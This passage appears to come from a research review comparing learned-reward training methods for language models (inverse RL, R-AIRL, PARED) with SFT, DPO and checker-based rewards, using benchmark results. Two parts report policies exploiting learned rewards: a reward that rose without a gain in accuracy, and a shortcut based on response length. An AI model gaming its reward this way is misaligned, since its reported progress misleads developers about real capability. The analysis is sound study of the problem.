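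Some other comparisons use a weaker SFT baseline than they need to. In the rePIRL tests, training on Claude's solutions lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 28.4 to 20.6, so beating SFT is weak evidence for rePIRL. The useful baseline is RLOO with the answer checker, which scored 31.7 to rePIRL's 33.5. Most of that gain comes from a competition set of 30 problems, where the score rose from 3.3 to 10.0 per cent, a difference of two problems. On coding, the gain over RLOO was larger, at 3.6 points.

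DPO is another strong alternative, and it needs no new rollouts during training. Wiliński and colleagues applied it after SFT, with the demonstrations as preferred responses and saved model responses as rejected ones. The resulting model won 82.0 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, with an uncertainty interval that overlaps PARED's.

When a program can check a task's answers, a checker may use less compute and be more accurate than a learned reward. Fanconi and colleagues also trained their models with a checker's reward, and these scored 1 to 5 points higher than the best version of R-AIRL in all nine tests. R-AIRL itself uses something close to a checker, because it counts a rollout as a good example if its final answer matches the demonstration's. When the demonstration is correct, that comparison shows whether the rollout is correct too.

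This matching raised the share of GSM8K problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved from 31 to 56 per cent. Without it, the classifier learned to separate expert solutions from the model's own. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with matching, and reached 0.54 when the researchers also trained the classifier on expert solutions with deliberate errors. With those solutions included, the reward's correlation with formatting was 0.11, down from 0.28 in the original version.

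A discriminator's reward also changes as the policy changes, so its average does not show whether the responses are improving, whereas a checker's average reward is the share of correct answers. In some R-AIRL runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, most often when the discriminator scored every token. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.8 per cent of GSM8K problems when the discriminator scored only the last token, and 38.4 per cent when it scored every token. To notice such a failure during training, a developer needs test problems with known answers, and with enough of them could reward correct answers directly instead of learning a reward.

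A smaller reward model can still be exploited. Wiliński and colleagues found a shortcut involving response length in PARED, even though its reward uses only eight features. Because the model was small, they could see which feature was responsible.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. The largest model in the table has 8 billion parameters, and most of the demonstrations came from stronger models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to learn from and would need demonstrations from skilled people. People did write the GSM8K demonstrations, but those problems are at school level.

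### The case for learning a reward

According to the tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, SFT teaches a model to imitate an expert, while RLHF teaches it to tell better responses from worse ones, which should help it generalize. IRL is appealing because it tries to teach the second skill using only demonstrations.

The reward models that Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained on general conversations improved from 55.9 to 69.8 per cent on a public test of choosing the better of two responses, but their accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2 to 48.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. Ordinary conversations may contain too few examples of how to handle dangerous requests.

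Demonstrations and comparisons both leave the reward ambiguous. According to the tutorial, many rewards fit a set of comparisons equally well unless the reward of one reference response is already known.

An explicit reward also has uses that SFT does not directly support. Fanconi and colleagues used theirs to choose the best of 16 responses, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. They also inserted single errors into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the largest drop was within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent by chance.

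A learned reward can help most where a checker gives little information. Wu and colleagues trained a policy only on problems the starting model had failed to solve. A checker gives nearly every early attempt at such problems the same score, so accuracy barely changed for a long time. With the learned reward, accuracy started improving early and ended higher. They also suggest combining a learned reward with a penalty for long reasoning, so a model could become more concise without losing what it had learned from the expert.

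Many tasks, such as explaining something to a child, have no correct answer to check against. The PARED experiments included RL on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no demonstrations in the reward. After SFT, this RL lowered the win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 per cent, while PARED, which also used those scores, raised it to 85.8 per cent. This suggests that the demonstrations contained information about what suits each audience that the general scores didn't measure.
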